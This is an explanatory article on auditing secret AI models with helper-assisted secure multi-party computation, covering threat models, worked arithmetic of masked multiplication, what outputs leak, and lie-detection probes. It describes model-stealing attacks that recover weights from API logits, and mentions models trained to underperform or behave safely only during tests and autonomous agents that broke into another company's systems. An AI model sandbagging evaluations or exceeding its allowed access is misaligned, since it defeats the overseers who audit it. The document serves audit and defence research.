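# Auditing secret AI models with helper-assisted secure computation

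## Why outside audits need secure computation, and what it offers

In an outside audit, an independent body (the auditor) examines an AI model built by a company (the developer). In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor puts a set of test questions to the model, scores the answers and reports the score, such as how often the model gives usable help with a cyberattack. Secure multi-party computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography that dates from the early 1980s, lets the two run such a test while the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps its questions secret. One variant adds a third party, the helper, which makes the cryptography much faster but requires an extra assumption about whom to trust.

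### Secret weights and secret tests

A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine what it does. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so developers guard the weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the money spent on training, the intellectual property and the potential for misuse. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for specialised work, but they are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received unencrypted frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

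The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If they reach the developer, they can end up in later training data, and a model that has already seen the questions will score well on them regardless of its ability on other questions. This often happens by accident. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform on the particular tasks in an evaluation, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

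Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Each side has a private set of things it wants to withhold and a required set of things it needs from the other side. The problem is mutual when each side's required set overlaps the other's private set. It is less obvious why the developer's required set would overlap the auditor's private set, since the developer has no direct need to read the test questions. But the developer wants to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, and the easy way to check is to watch the auditor run the tests.

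The usual compromise is an application programming interface (API), which lets the auditor send questions to a model running on the developer's machines. This protects the weights but little else, since the developer can read and log every question. Some developers offer to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues think it is unclear whether an auditor could ever verify this. They cite OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, holding back the fully private set.

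The auditor also cannot tell which model is answering. A developer could run one version for the test and sell another, or alter the answers before the auditor receives them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that recognised official tests from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls at full strength only during those tests. Cheating would take an AI developer less ingenuity, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions fingerprinting techniques that may detect significant changes to a model's weights from its outward behaviour, but adds that their limits need more rigorous study.

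The problem became more pressing on December 3, 2026, when the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Under voluntary arrangements, an evaluator has little leverage because a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. A method that lets both sides keep their secrets would remove one reason to walk away.

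### Computing on shares

The developer could give the weights, and the auditor the questions, to a neutral intermediary that runs the test and reports the score. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, since developers would have to cede some control and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

MPC replaces the intermediary with a procedure. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Sun and Makri, defines MPC as a way for parties who distrust one another to compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing about each other's inputs beyond what the output implies. In an audit, the inputs would be the model's weights and the questions, the function would run and score the model, and the output would be the score.

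Many MPC protocols rest on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when someone adds them all together. Suppose the developer's secret is 42, and all arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 99 and wraps round past 99, like a clock. The developer picks a random number, say 87, keeps it, and sends the auditor 55, because 87 + 55 = 142, which wraps to 42. The 55 alone tells the auditor nothing, since every secret from 0 to 99 fits it equally well. Now the auditor shares a secret of its own, 30, as 64 for the developer and 66 for itself. Each party adds the two shares it holds:

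- developer: 87 + 64 = 151, which wraps to 51
- auditor: 55 + 66 = 121, which wraps to 21

The two results, 51 and 21, are shares of 72, which is 42 + 30. The parties have added two secret numbers without showing them to each other, and they can keep computing directly on these shares. If they published the 72, the developer could subtract its own 42 and recover the auditor's 30. Secret sharing hides the inputs during the computation, but it doesn't limit what the output reveals about them.

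Multiplication is harder because the product of two shared numbers includes cross terms, in which one party's share multiplies the other's, and neither party can compute those alone. Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. The parties receive in advance shares of random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* = *a* × *b*, and use up one such triple each time they multiply two secrets. Random values that satisfy a known relation like this are called correlated randomness. Since 2009, many protocols have produced it in a separate preprocessing phase, which can run before anyone knows the inputs, so that the online phase, which needs the inputs, runs quickly. Running a neural network involves mostly multiplications, so an audit would use enormous amounts of correlated randomness.

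### What the parties might do, and what protection costs

Cryptographers classify protocols by how badly corrupt parties may behave and how many there may be. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false numbers or quitting halfway. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. In the dishonest-majority setting, all but one may be corrupt, and the protocol must still protect the remaining honest party.

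An audit lands in the hardest category on both counts. A developer with a product to launch has a motive to improve its score, so the auditor cannot simply assume that it will follow the protocol. And with only two parties, "fewer than half" means none at all: an honest majority would require both to be honest, which is the very thing in doubt. (Even malicious security covers only the computation itself. It does not stop a developer from entering the weights of some other, tamer model at the start.)

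Protection this strong is slow. Some of the extra time goes to handling tags, which are extra values attached to the secret ones so that changes can be detected. Producing the correlated randomness has traditionally taken more. Without a trusted party to supply it, the parties must generate it jointly, using computationally heavy tools such as homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and check that no one has tampered with it. For SPDZ, a 2012 protocol that much later work builds on, Sun and Makri list 13 milliseconds to prepare one multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. At that rate, a million multiplications need about three and a half hours of preparation and 50 seconds of online work.

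Those figures are old. The same survey reports that MASCOT, a protocol from 2016, improved triple production 72-fold, which would cut the three and a half hours to about three minutes. But Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, still put the gap between these protocols and those with weaker security at an order of magnitude.

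They also describe a second drawback, which could matter more to an auditor than speed. In protocols of this kind, a malicious party can learn the output and then abort, so that the others get nothing. A developer that saw a bad score could abort before the auditor saw it. Fairness is the guarantee that either all parties get the result or none does. It is part of what cryptographers call full security, which Cleve's 1986 results rule out in general when a majority may be dishonest. In *Fully-Secure MPC with Minimal Trust*, Ishai, Patra and colleagues (2022) get round those results by bringing in an outside party.

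### The helper

The helper is such an outside party. It has no input and receives no output. It supplies correlated randomness, and the other parties assume that it is semi-honest and colludes with nobody. With Beaver's triples, for example, the helper saves a lot of work because it can pick *a* and *b*, multiply them as ordinary numbers, and hand out shares of *a*, *b* and their product without homomorphic encryption. It never sees the weights or the questions, so the parties trust it with far less than they would an intermediary that sees both, but they still depend on it to keep its random numbers secret.

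According to Wang and colleagues, the first versions of helper-assisted computation assumed a fully honest helper with minimal abilities. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation with a Helper*, Schneider (2018) described three semi-honest cloud providers computing on a client's data, one of them a helper that only assists and holds no share of the secret. Schneider found that a helper does not strengthen confidentiality as an additional ordinary party often does, but it can reduce communication, in favourable cases to about one bit for each logical AND.

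Ishai and colleagues asked how little an outside helper could do and still make full security possible. They limited the helper to a single call and a size that does not grow with the computation. Wang and colleagues credit them with the first semi-honest, non-colluding helper, but given Schneider's earlier paper, this seems true only for protocols against malicious parties. Ishai and colleagues' work achieved fairness but ran inefficiently. *Assisted MPC* (Muth and Katzenbeisser, 2022) gained speed by moving the preprocessing to a helper, but its protocol left the parties exposed to an abort.

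*Asterisk* (Karmakar, Koti and colleagues, 2024), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a system of the same name that is both fast and fair. The system withstands a dishonest majority of malicious parties and calls on the helper a fixed number of times, however long the computation. Preprocessing ran 228 to 288 times faster than in the best previous dishonest-majority protocol. In the online phase, 100 parties completed a computation with a million multiplications in about 20 seconds. An audit would have two parties rather than 100, but it would need far more computation, because a language model with a billion weights performs very roughly a billion multiplications for every word or part of a word it processes.

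Karmakar and colleagues argue that assuming a helper is more realistic than assuming an honest majority, because many applications already have a central body that could serve as the helper. Their example is the operator of a dark pool, a private exchange where traders place large orders hidden from the rest of the market. It is much less obvious who could fill this role in an AI audit.

Asterisk is a general-purpose system that is poorly suited to neural networks. It offers addition, multiplication and dot products, but its method for comparing numbers takes too many rounds of messages for the nonlinear steps that a network repeats constantly. In 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues replaced these steps with polynomials that the parties can evaluate in two rounds, and ran the result on seven convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. The first version of their paper, *Efficient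 Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (2025), also introduced a name for Asterisk's setting, the Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority model, or HA-MSDM. *Breaking the Barrier for Asynchronous MPC with a Friend* (Karmakar, Kate and colleagues, 2025) has since extended fairness to communication networks in which messages may arrive arbitrarily late.

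### From clients' data to audits

None of these protocols was designed for auditing. Wang and colleagues work on private inference, in which a client obtains a model's prediction without showing its data to the service provider or learning the model's parameters. They have in mind medical records, financial transactions and facial images. An auditor with a secret test question is in the same position as a client with a private photograph, and the model is secret in both cases. The security proofs do not depend on what the numbers represent, so it seems fairly safe to infer that the guarantees would also hold in an audit, provided that the parties and the helper meet the assumptions.

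Other parts of the work are harder to apply to audits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the inference service provider could be the helper because it holds no input data. In an audit, the developer supplies the weights, which are an input, so it cannot also be the helper. The experiments cover only image recognition, and Wang and colleagues leave transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to future work.

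As of December 2026, no published audit of a proprietary model appears to have used malicious-secure MPC with a helper. The nearest precedent is a hardware-based pilot published in November 2026. Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides its data from the machine's operator. They believe this was the first time the technology had kept one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark secret from each other.

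## Defining the audit: who takes part, what is computed and what is revealed

The developer and the auditor must agree on exactly what to compute before they run an audit by secure computation, because the cryptography keeps everything secret except the result. Cryptographers specify the computation as an ideal function, an imaginary and perfectly trustworthy machine that takes both sides' secrets, does one calculation, outputs the result and erases the rest. A protocol is secure if it gives no party more knowledge or influence than that machine would.

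In a basic audit the developer enters the weights *W*, and the auditor enters a set *Q* of questions *q*₁ to *q*ₙ and a scoring rule *S*. If *M* is the model's architecture, the function is

*F*(*W*, *Q*, *S*) = *S*(*M*(*W*, *q*₁), …, *M*(*W*, *q*ₙ))

The machine runs the model on every question, applies the scoring rule to the answers, and releases only what the rule returns. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same form in *TRUCE*, a system for testing models on private benchmarks. Their rule returns the fraction of answers that match their labels. They note that an audit function could return only whether the model passed.

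The function must also specify who gets the result. A score can go to both sides without much harm, but full answers would reveal a lot about the questions to the developer. A standard remedy is for the auditor to enter a long random number as an extra secret input. The function adds this number to the answers before releasing them, and only the auditor can subtract it to recover the answers.

An ideal function puts no limits on what the parties enter. The developer could enter another model's weights, and the auditor could write a scoring rule that outputs part of its input as the score. Security proofs don't rule this out, because the function would still be computed as specified. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) explicitly excludes from its threat model data owners who forge their inputs so that the output reveals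 private information, and describes this exclusion as in line with related work. The developer therefore needs some say over *S*.

The auditor may want to hide *S* as well because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the metric can tune the model to it. If an auditor measures only how many of the true positives a classifier catches, the developer can raise that number by making the classifier flag more inputs of every kind. A reasonable compromise is to agree openly on the form of the rule (compare each answer with a key, count the matches, return a whole number from 0 to 1,000) and keep the key secret.

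*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute divided access in a similar way. The setup hid the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and the model weights from the institute, but Anthropic could read and approve the evaluation code. The trial used a secure enclave instead of MPC, and the old, public GPT-2 model and an open biology dataset stood in for the secret weights and questions.

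### Secret questions and who checks them

Evaluators often leak test questions to developers. Rajore and colleagues cite a review by Balloccu and others (2024), which found that evaluators in 42 percent of the papers examined may have given test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through interfaces whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on it. The data came to 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Translating or rewording the questions does not reliably solve the problem, since a model that has seen the English original may carry the answer over to another language. Methods exist for detecting contamination afterwards, but Rajore and colleagues consider none of them foolproof.

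There are also reasons other than contamination to keep test questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, can themselves contain harmful information. Beers and Toner add that a private auditing firm may treat its prompts as intellectual property.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the questions are good. Rajore and colleagues suggest a spot check. The questions' owner publishes a commitment to each one, a short value that fixes the question without revealing it. A checker picks 100 commitments at random, and the owner opens them to reveal the questions. If fewer than 95 percent of all the questions were sound, the chance of all 100 passing would be below 0.6 percent. The check uses up 100 questions, so in an audit a third party would be a better checker than the developer. The owner must also prove that the questions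 entered later are the ones it committed to.

### Four outputs compared

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 secret multiple-choice questions. The score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001 bits, or just under 10. Whichever questions the auditor chooses, it cannot learn more than that about the weights from the score. A model with a billion 16-bit weights holds 16 billion bits.

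Other outputs have much higher ceilings. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 16-bit numbers. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers produce as they process an input.

| Output for 1,000 questions | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Total score | 10 bits |
| Option chosen for each question | 2,000 bits |
| Full answers of 200 tokens each | 3.3 million bits |
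| Activations from one layer, 4,096 numbers per question | 66 million bits |
| Probabilities of all possible next tokens, once per question | 1.6 billion bits |

Real text contains much less information than its ceiling allows, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. The ceilings also measure only the amount of information, and even one bit can be embarrassing if it shows that a model failed a safety test.

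A pass or fail result shows the auditor which side of an agreed threshold the model fell on, and the developer reveals almost nothing else. This may be enough to check a legal requirement or a published promise. The result doesn't show whether the model passed narrowly, and a model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time by chance.

A total score lets the auditor compare models, or follow one model over time. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, its accuracy on questions of the same kind is probably between 67 and 73 percent. But the auditor cannot see why the model lost points, and a model that refused 300 questions gets the same score as one that answered them incorrectly. The total still reveals at most 10 bits of information, although a dishonest auditor could choose which ones. It could enter one question 256 times, another 128 times, and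 so on down to once, leave the remaining places blank, and work out nine separate results from the total. The parties could forbid exact duplicates, but paraphrases would be harder to catch.

Full answers let the auditor see refusals, argue about borderline cases and notice problems that nobody had thought to score. They also give the auditor material for training an imitation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes such imitation, which copies what a model does, from attacks that recover its internal parts. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved 0.76 percent of the school-level maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Training on questions paired with final answers raised this to 3.43 percent, while training on the full reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. The difference was much smaller on the harder MATH benchmark,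 where the model solved 12 to 16 percent after training on the reasoning and 11 percent after training on answers alone. A developer seems to give up far more by releasing the reasoning than by releasing only the final answer, though how much more depends on the task.

Measurements of a model's internals can reveal things that its answers do not. An auditor might use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something such as lying from the model's activations. Running the probe outside the secure computation exposes the raw activations, which reveal a lot about the model. With enough of them from the last layer and the matching outputs, an auditor could solve for the model's final weight matrix by ordinary linear algebra. If the probe runs inside the secure computation, only its verdict is revealed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*,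 call this kind of access "de facto white-box", meaning that the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters.

### How outputs give away weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed on commercial systems that outputs can reveal exact weights even when the model stays on the developer's machines. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, by a large matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities. The hidden size *h* is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. So each output may be a list of 32,000 logits, but every such list is a mixture of the same *h* columns of the matrix.

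Carlini and colleagues sent a model random prompts, collected the lists of logits, and counted how many were linearly independent. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it stopped at 2,048, because that is the model's hidden size, *h*. The same calculation yields the model's final matrix, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Commercial APIs typically showed only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of logits, but they let users add a bias to chosen tokens. The attackers used this bias to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, then compared each with a fixed reference token to rebuild the whole list. They extracted the final matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary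 Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same weakness to estimate that size at about 4,096.

The attack recovered one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that the queries the attack used are no longer available on major models. Many frontier APIs still expose the top 20 logits, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026).

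An interface that returns only the chosen token can still leak information about the logits if users may set biases. Carlini and colleagues had already recovered the differences between logits by adjusting the biases until the choice flipped. In exact arithmetic, this method cannot recover the logits themselves, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no choice. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered this shared amount by exploiting rounding. The gap between neighbouring numbers that a computer can store doubles at every power of two, so a tiny bias that changes the choice when the logits are just below 32 may be rounded away when they are just above it. Under stated assumptions, at most 52 queries reveal two logits exactly. Chen and Gong also extracted the output layer of a small model, again up to a scrambling.

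An audit function can remove much of this risk by not offering logit biases. The parties can also limit queries, but the limit should count the lists of logits released, since one question can yield many. Carlini's calculation needs more lists than the model's hidden size, *h*. If 1,000 questions yield one list each, the auditor has too few for any model with a hidden size above 1,000. If the function releases the logits behind every token of a 200-token answer, the same 1,000 questions yield 200,000 lists, far more than the auditor needs.

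Query limits should be easier to enforce in an audit than on a public API, where an attacker can open many accounts. Some other defences become harder if the developer cannot see the queries. For example, it cannot watch for suspicious patterns in them, as Carlini and colleagues suggest and Bucknall and colleagues similarly hope.

Rounding the output, or showing only the top few probabilities, protects a model less than it appears to. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves that when an interface returns true probabilities for the top tokens, the remaining uncertainty is only as large as the hidden probability, so little is protected if the top 20 tokens account for 99 percent. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites several attacks on neural networks that need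 only the top label, along with a paper by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja whose title describes output rounding as "not a free defense". In 2024 Carlini and colleagues judged that the earlier attacks in this family did not scale to production language models.

Scoring inside the computation lets the auditor use the model's next-token probabilities without seeing them. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators want these probabilities partly to avoid running each question many times, and partly to compute measures such as the Brier score, which shows how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The function could compute the Brier score from the hidden probabilities and release one rounded average. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) takes a related approach to fairness audits, designing queries to reveal so little that recovering the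 model from them is computationally hard under standard assumptions.

### What stays visible

An MPC audit does not hide some facts about the model, because the parties need them to run the protocol. Rajore and colleagues state that MPC systems assume everyone knows the model's architecture. The parties must know the dimensions of two hidden matrices to multiply them, so the auditor learns the number of layers and the size of each. The helper would learn them too, since it has to prepare random material for every step. The audit therefore reveals the model's hidden size at the start, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to work it out through an attack.

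Developers may resent revealing a model's architecture, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as commercially sensitive. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, which comes partly from architectural innovations, halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The developer could disguise a layer's size by padding it with zeros, but this would require extra computation. A secure enclave can hide the architecture entirely, which Rajore and colleagues list as one of its advantages.

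The questions and answers also leak information. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and warn that encrypting inputs and weights can still leave sequence length, batch size, token count and traffic volume exposed. Some researchers model these leaks formally, while others leave them out.

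In an audit, a developer might recognise a benchmark it has seen before from the lengths of 1,000 questions alone. The number of generated tokens may reveal even more, since a very short answer to a dangerous question is probably a refusal. The parties can prevent both leaks by padding every question to the same length, always generating the same number of tokens, and hiding where the real answer ends. If the average answer is 50 tokens and the limit is 200, the model generates four times as many tokens as it needs.

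### Who grades the answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade in secret because the function only has to compare the chosen option with a hidden key. Many safety questions have no such key and need expert judgement, such as whether a set of instructions would really help someone build a weapon. The function must then release the answers for human experts to read, and the developer's exposure in the example rises from 10 bits to as much as 3.3 million.

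The alternative is an automatic grader, a second language model that reads each answer inside the computation and returns a verdict. The auditor then sees only the total, but the parties must run two models. Das and colleagues project that current methods would need minutes to hours of computing per token for a model with about 70 billion weights, so a grader near that size would add a lot of computing time. Its verdict can be a single token, but it has to process the question, the answer and the grading instructions.

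A grader with public weights should need less communication than a secret model of the same size. In the sharing schemes that Wang and colleagues describe, the parties can multiply a shared value by a public number without exchanging any messages. They can multiply by the grader's weights this way, though other steps, including the nonlinear ones, still need communication. But the developer can also study a public grader and train its model to score well on it.

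The parties could also combine the two methods by releasing a random 50 of the 1,000 answers to human experts, who would grade them and check how often the automatic grader agrees. The developer would then expose 5 percent of the answers, and the auditor would have some basis for trusting the rest of the grades.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors and developers usually settle access by negotiation. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, which took six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount this case and measure how much additional access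 helps. They trained probes on three tasks, varying each probe's depth of access to the model, number of queries and size.

The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs. A secure computation that returned one number would serve such an audit well.

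In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final prediction detected this no better than chance, but each of several kinds of deeper access to the model improved detection. A malicious-secure computation should make this test largely unnecessary, because the two parties jointly compute each response from the question the auditor entered.

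Lie detection is the task most relevant to the choice of output. Goyal and colleagues tested four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts but no activations. They reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer near the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and the same layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although scores for one model, Mistral, kept improving with more layers.

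So an auditor looking for lies could ask for one layer instead of the whole model. The probes had at most 30,000 parameters, so running one inside the secure computation would add almost no computation beyond running the model itself. Training a probe is harder, because Goyal and colleagues trained a separate one for each language model, and an auditor would need activations from the secret model to do the same. They condensed each reply's activations to 256 numbers per layer. With 16-bit numbers, 100 training examples from one layer would take up about 50 kilobytes, which a developer might agree to release for public example questions. Otherwise the parties would have to train the probe inside the secure computation too.

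Even then, the probe may work poorly on kinds of lies it was not trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on lies that models were instructed to tell. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind but 0.67 on kinds that were not in the training data. For some of these other kinds, deeper access made the results worse.

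## Running the model on hidden data with a helper

Once the developer and the auditor have agreed on a function and found a helper, they run the model on numbers that neither can read in full. The protocol that Wang and colleagues built on Asterisk does this in three phases. In the setup phase, the parties and the helper agree on keys for generating random numbers. In preprocessing, the helper deals out masks, which are random numbers that hide a value when added to it. In the online phase, the developer and the auditor compute on masked values while the helper waits.

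### Setup and preprocessing

Each pair (developer and helper, auditor and helper, developer and auditor) agrees on a secret key, and all three agree on a fourth. A pseudorandom function turns a key and a counter into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Parties that share a key can therefore generate the same numbers without sending each other anything.

The helper then prepares a mask for every number in the computation, including weights, inputs and intermediate results, and knows each mask in full. The developer knows the masks for its weights, and the auditor knows the masks for its questions, because each has to add them to its own numbers. They otherwise hold only secret shares of the masks. They also hold shares of each mask's tag, which later lets them detect tampering.

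Preprocessing needs few messages. For a new random mask, each party generates its share from a key that the helper also has. The helper generates the same two shares and adds them, so it learns the mask without any communication. The mask's tag takes one message, because the two tag shares must add up to a particular number. One party generates its tag share from its key, and the helper sends the other party the remainder. For a value that is already determined, such as the product of two masks, the helper sends two numbers, one for the value and one for its tag. Only the helper sends anything in this phase, and it is assumed to follow the protocol, so neither party can corrupt the preprocessed values.

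This efficiency depends on a network that delivers messages within a known time. In their later design for networks without that guarantee, Karmakar and colleagues prove that preprocessing with a dishonest majority requires oblivious transfer. This is a more demanding technique that lets one party receive one of two messages without the sender learning which.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

In the online phase, the developer and the auditor both see every secret value *x* in masked form, m_x = x + λ_x, where λ_x is its mask. The helper does not see m_x.

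Addition needs no messages. The sum of two masked values is the masked sum, and its mask is the sum of the two masks, which the parties can compute on their shares. Multiplication takes more work because masks get mixed into the product:

m_x m_y = (x + λ_x)(y + λ_y) = xy + xλ_y + yλ_x + λ_xλ_y

The parties want only xy, hidden under a new mask λ_z. Subtracting m_xλ_y removes the term xλ_y, along with one λ_xλ_y. Subtracting m_yλ_x removes yλ_x and another λ_xλ_y, which is one too many, so the parties add one back. Adding the new mask gives the rule:

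m_z = m_x m_y − m_xλ_y − m_yλ_x + λ_xλ_y + λ_z = xy + λ_z

Both parties know m_x and m_y. They hold λ_x, λ_y, λ_xλ_y and λ_z as shares, and the rule only adds these or multiplies them by known numbers, so each party can compute its share of m_z alone. The helper makes this possible by supplying shares of λ_xλ_y, which it can compute because it knows both masks.

Here is one multiplication with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers wrap round past 100. The developer's weight is 7 and the auditor's input is 5. The helper has prepared the masks 20 for the weight, 33 for the input and 50 for the output. The product of the first two masks is 660, which wraps to 54. The helper has also arranged these shares:

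| Hidden number | Developer's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight's mask, 20 | 61 | 60 |
| Input's mask, 33 | 90 | 44 |
| Product of those masks, 54 | 17 | 37 |
| Output mask, 50 | 72 | 79 |

The developer announces 7 + 20 = 27, and the auditor announces 5 + 33 = 38. Each then applies the rule to its own shares, and the developer alone adds the product 27 × 38, so that it counts once:

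- developer: 27 × 38 − 27 × 90 − 38 × 61 + 17 + 72 = −3,633, which wraps to 3
- auditor: −27 × 44 − 38 × 60 + 37 + 79 = −3,352, which wraps to 82

The auditor sends its 82 to the developer, who adds 3 and sends back the masked product, 85. Subtracting the output mask, 50, would give the true product, 7 × 5 = 35, but neither party knows the mask.

| | What it knows or sees | What stays hidden from it |
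|---|---|---|
| Developer | 7 and its mask 20; the masked values 27, 38 and 85; its own shares and the auditor's 82 | 5, 33, 50 and the result 35 |
| Auditor | 5 and its mask 33; the masked values 27, 38 and 85; its own shares | 7, 20, 50 and the result 35 |
| Helper | All the masks and their shares | 27, 38 and 85, and so 7, 5 and 35 |

If the helper saw the 27, it could subtract 20 and recover the weight, so the parties must hide every masked value from the helper.

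In a real audit, the 85 would go straight into the next calculation, and the parties would unmask only the final output. The helper would release the mask for that output once the tag check had passed.

The online part of a multiplication takes two rounds. The auditor sends its share to the developer in the first, and the developer sends back the total in the second. Beaver's method opens two numbers for each multiplication, one for each factor. Here both factors are already masked from earlier steps, so the parties open only the product. Wang and colleagues credit this saving to Turbospeedz, an earlier protocol. The drawback is that the preprocessing must follow the model's exact layout, because the helper has to know which two masks to multiply.

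Without a fresh output mask, the auditor could work out the developer's weight. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Wang and colleagues saved some communication by reusing the product of the input masks, 54 in the example, as the output mask. They argued that nobody could recover the two inputs or their product from the three masked values, but they overlooked that the auditor also knows its own input and mask. The auditor would see 35 + 54 = 89 as the masked product, and 7 is the only weight from 0 to 100 that fits everything it knows. The current version draws a new mask each time. The earlier protocol produced correct results, so running it would not have exposed the flaw. This is a good reason for an auditor and a developer to have specialists examine any protocol before relying on it.

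Each value also needs its own mask. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models by secure computation, generates a separate mask for every number. If the developer hid weights of 7 and 9 under the same mask of 20, the auditor would see 27 and 29 and learn that the weights differ by 2. Using the same masked weight in many multiplications is safe, since the auditor sees the same 27 each time. The developer can therefore send its masked weights once for all the questions.

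### Fractions and whole layers

Neural networks use fractions and negative numbers, but secret sharing works on whole numbers that wrap around. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a power of two and rounds the result to a whole number. Wang and colleagues keep 12 binary digits after the point, so they multiply by 4,096 and store 1.5 as 6,144. Negative numbers take the top half of the range, so if numbers wrap around at 256, −5 is stored as 251.

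Wang and colleagues use a power of two as the modulus instead of a prime such as 101, because processor arithmetic wraps around at powers of two and processors can divide by them by dropping bits. Their values have 88 bits, but they compute on 128-bit shares because tags are much weaker over a power of two and need the other 40 bits for security.

Multiplication doubles the number of digits after the point. With 4 fractional binary digits, 1.5 is encoded as 24 and 2.5 as 40. Multiplying the encodings gives 960, but the correct answer, 3.75, is encoded as 60. The parties have to divide by 16, a step called truncation, or each multiplication would add fractional digits until the numbers overflowed.

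In a system without tags, each party can truncate its own share. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to screen secret drug candidates with two servers that follow the protocol. The method fails when shares carry tags, because truncating the tag of a number does not give the tag of the truncated number. Other systems that are secure against malicious parties prepare matching pairs of full and truncated masks, which takes a lot of joint work.

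A helper can make these pairs with little work because it already knows the mask. Suppose the output mask for the product 960 is 1,000. The helper divides the mask by 16 in advance, drops the fraction, and deals out tagged shares of 62. Online, the parties see the masked product 1,960, divide it by 16, and drop the fraction to get 122. Subtracting the new mask, 62, gives a hidden value of 60, which is 960 divided by 16. This adds two numbers to preprocessing, for a total of five per multiplication, and no extra messages online.

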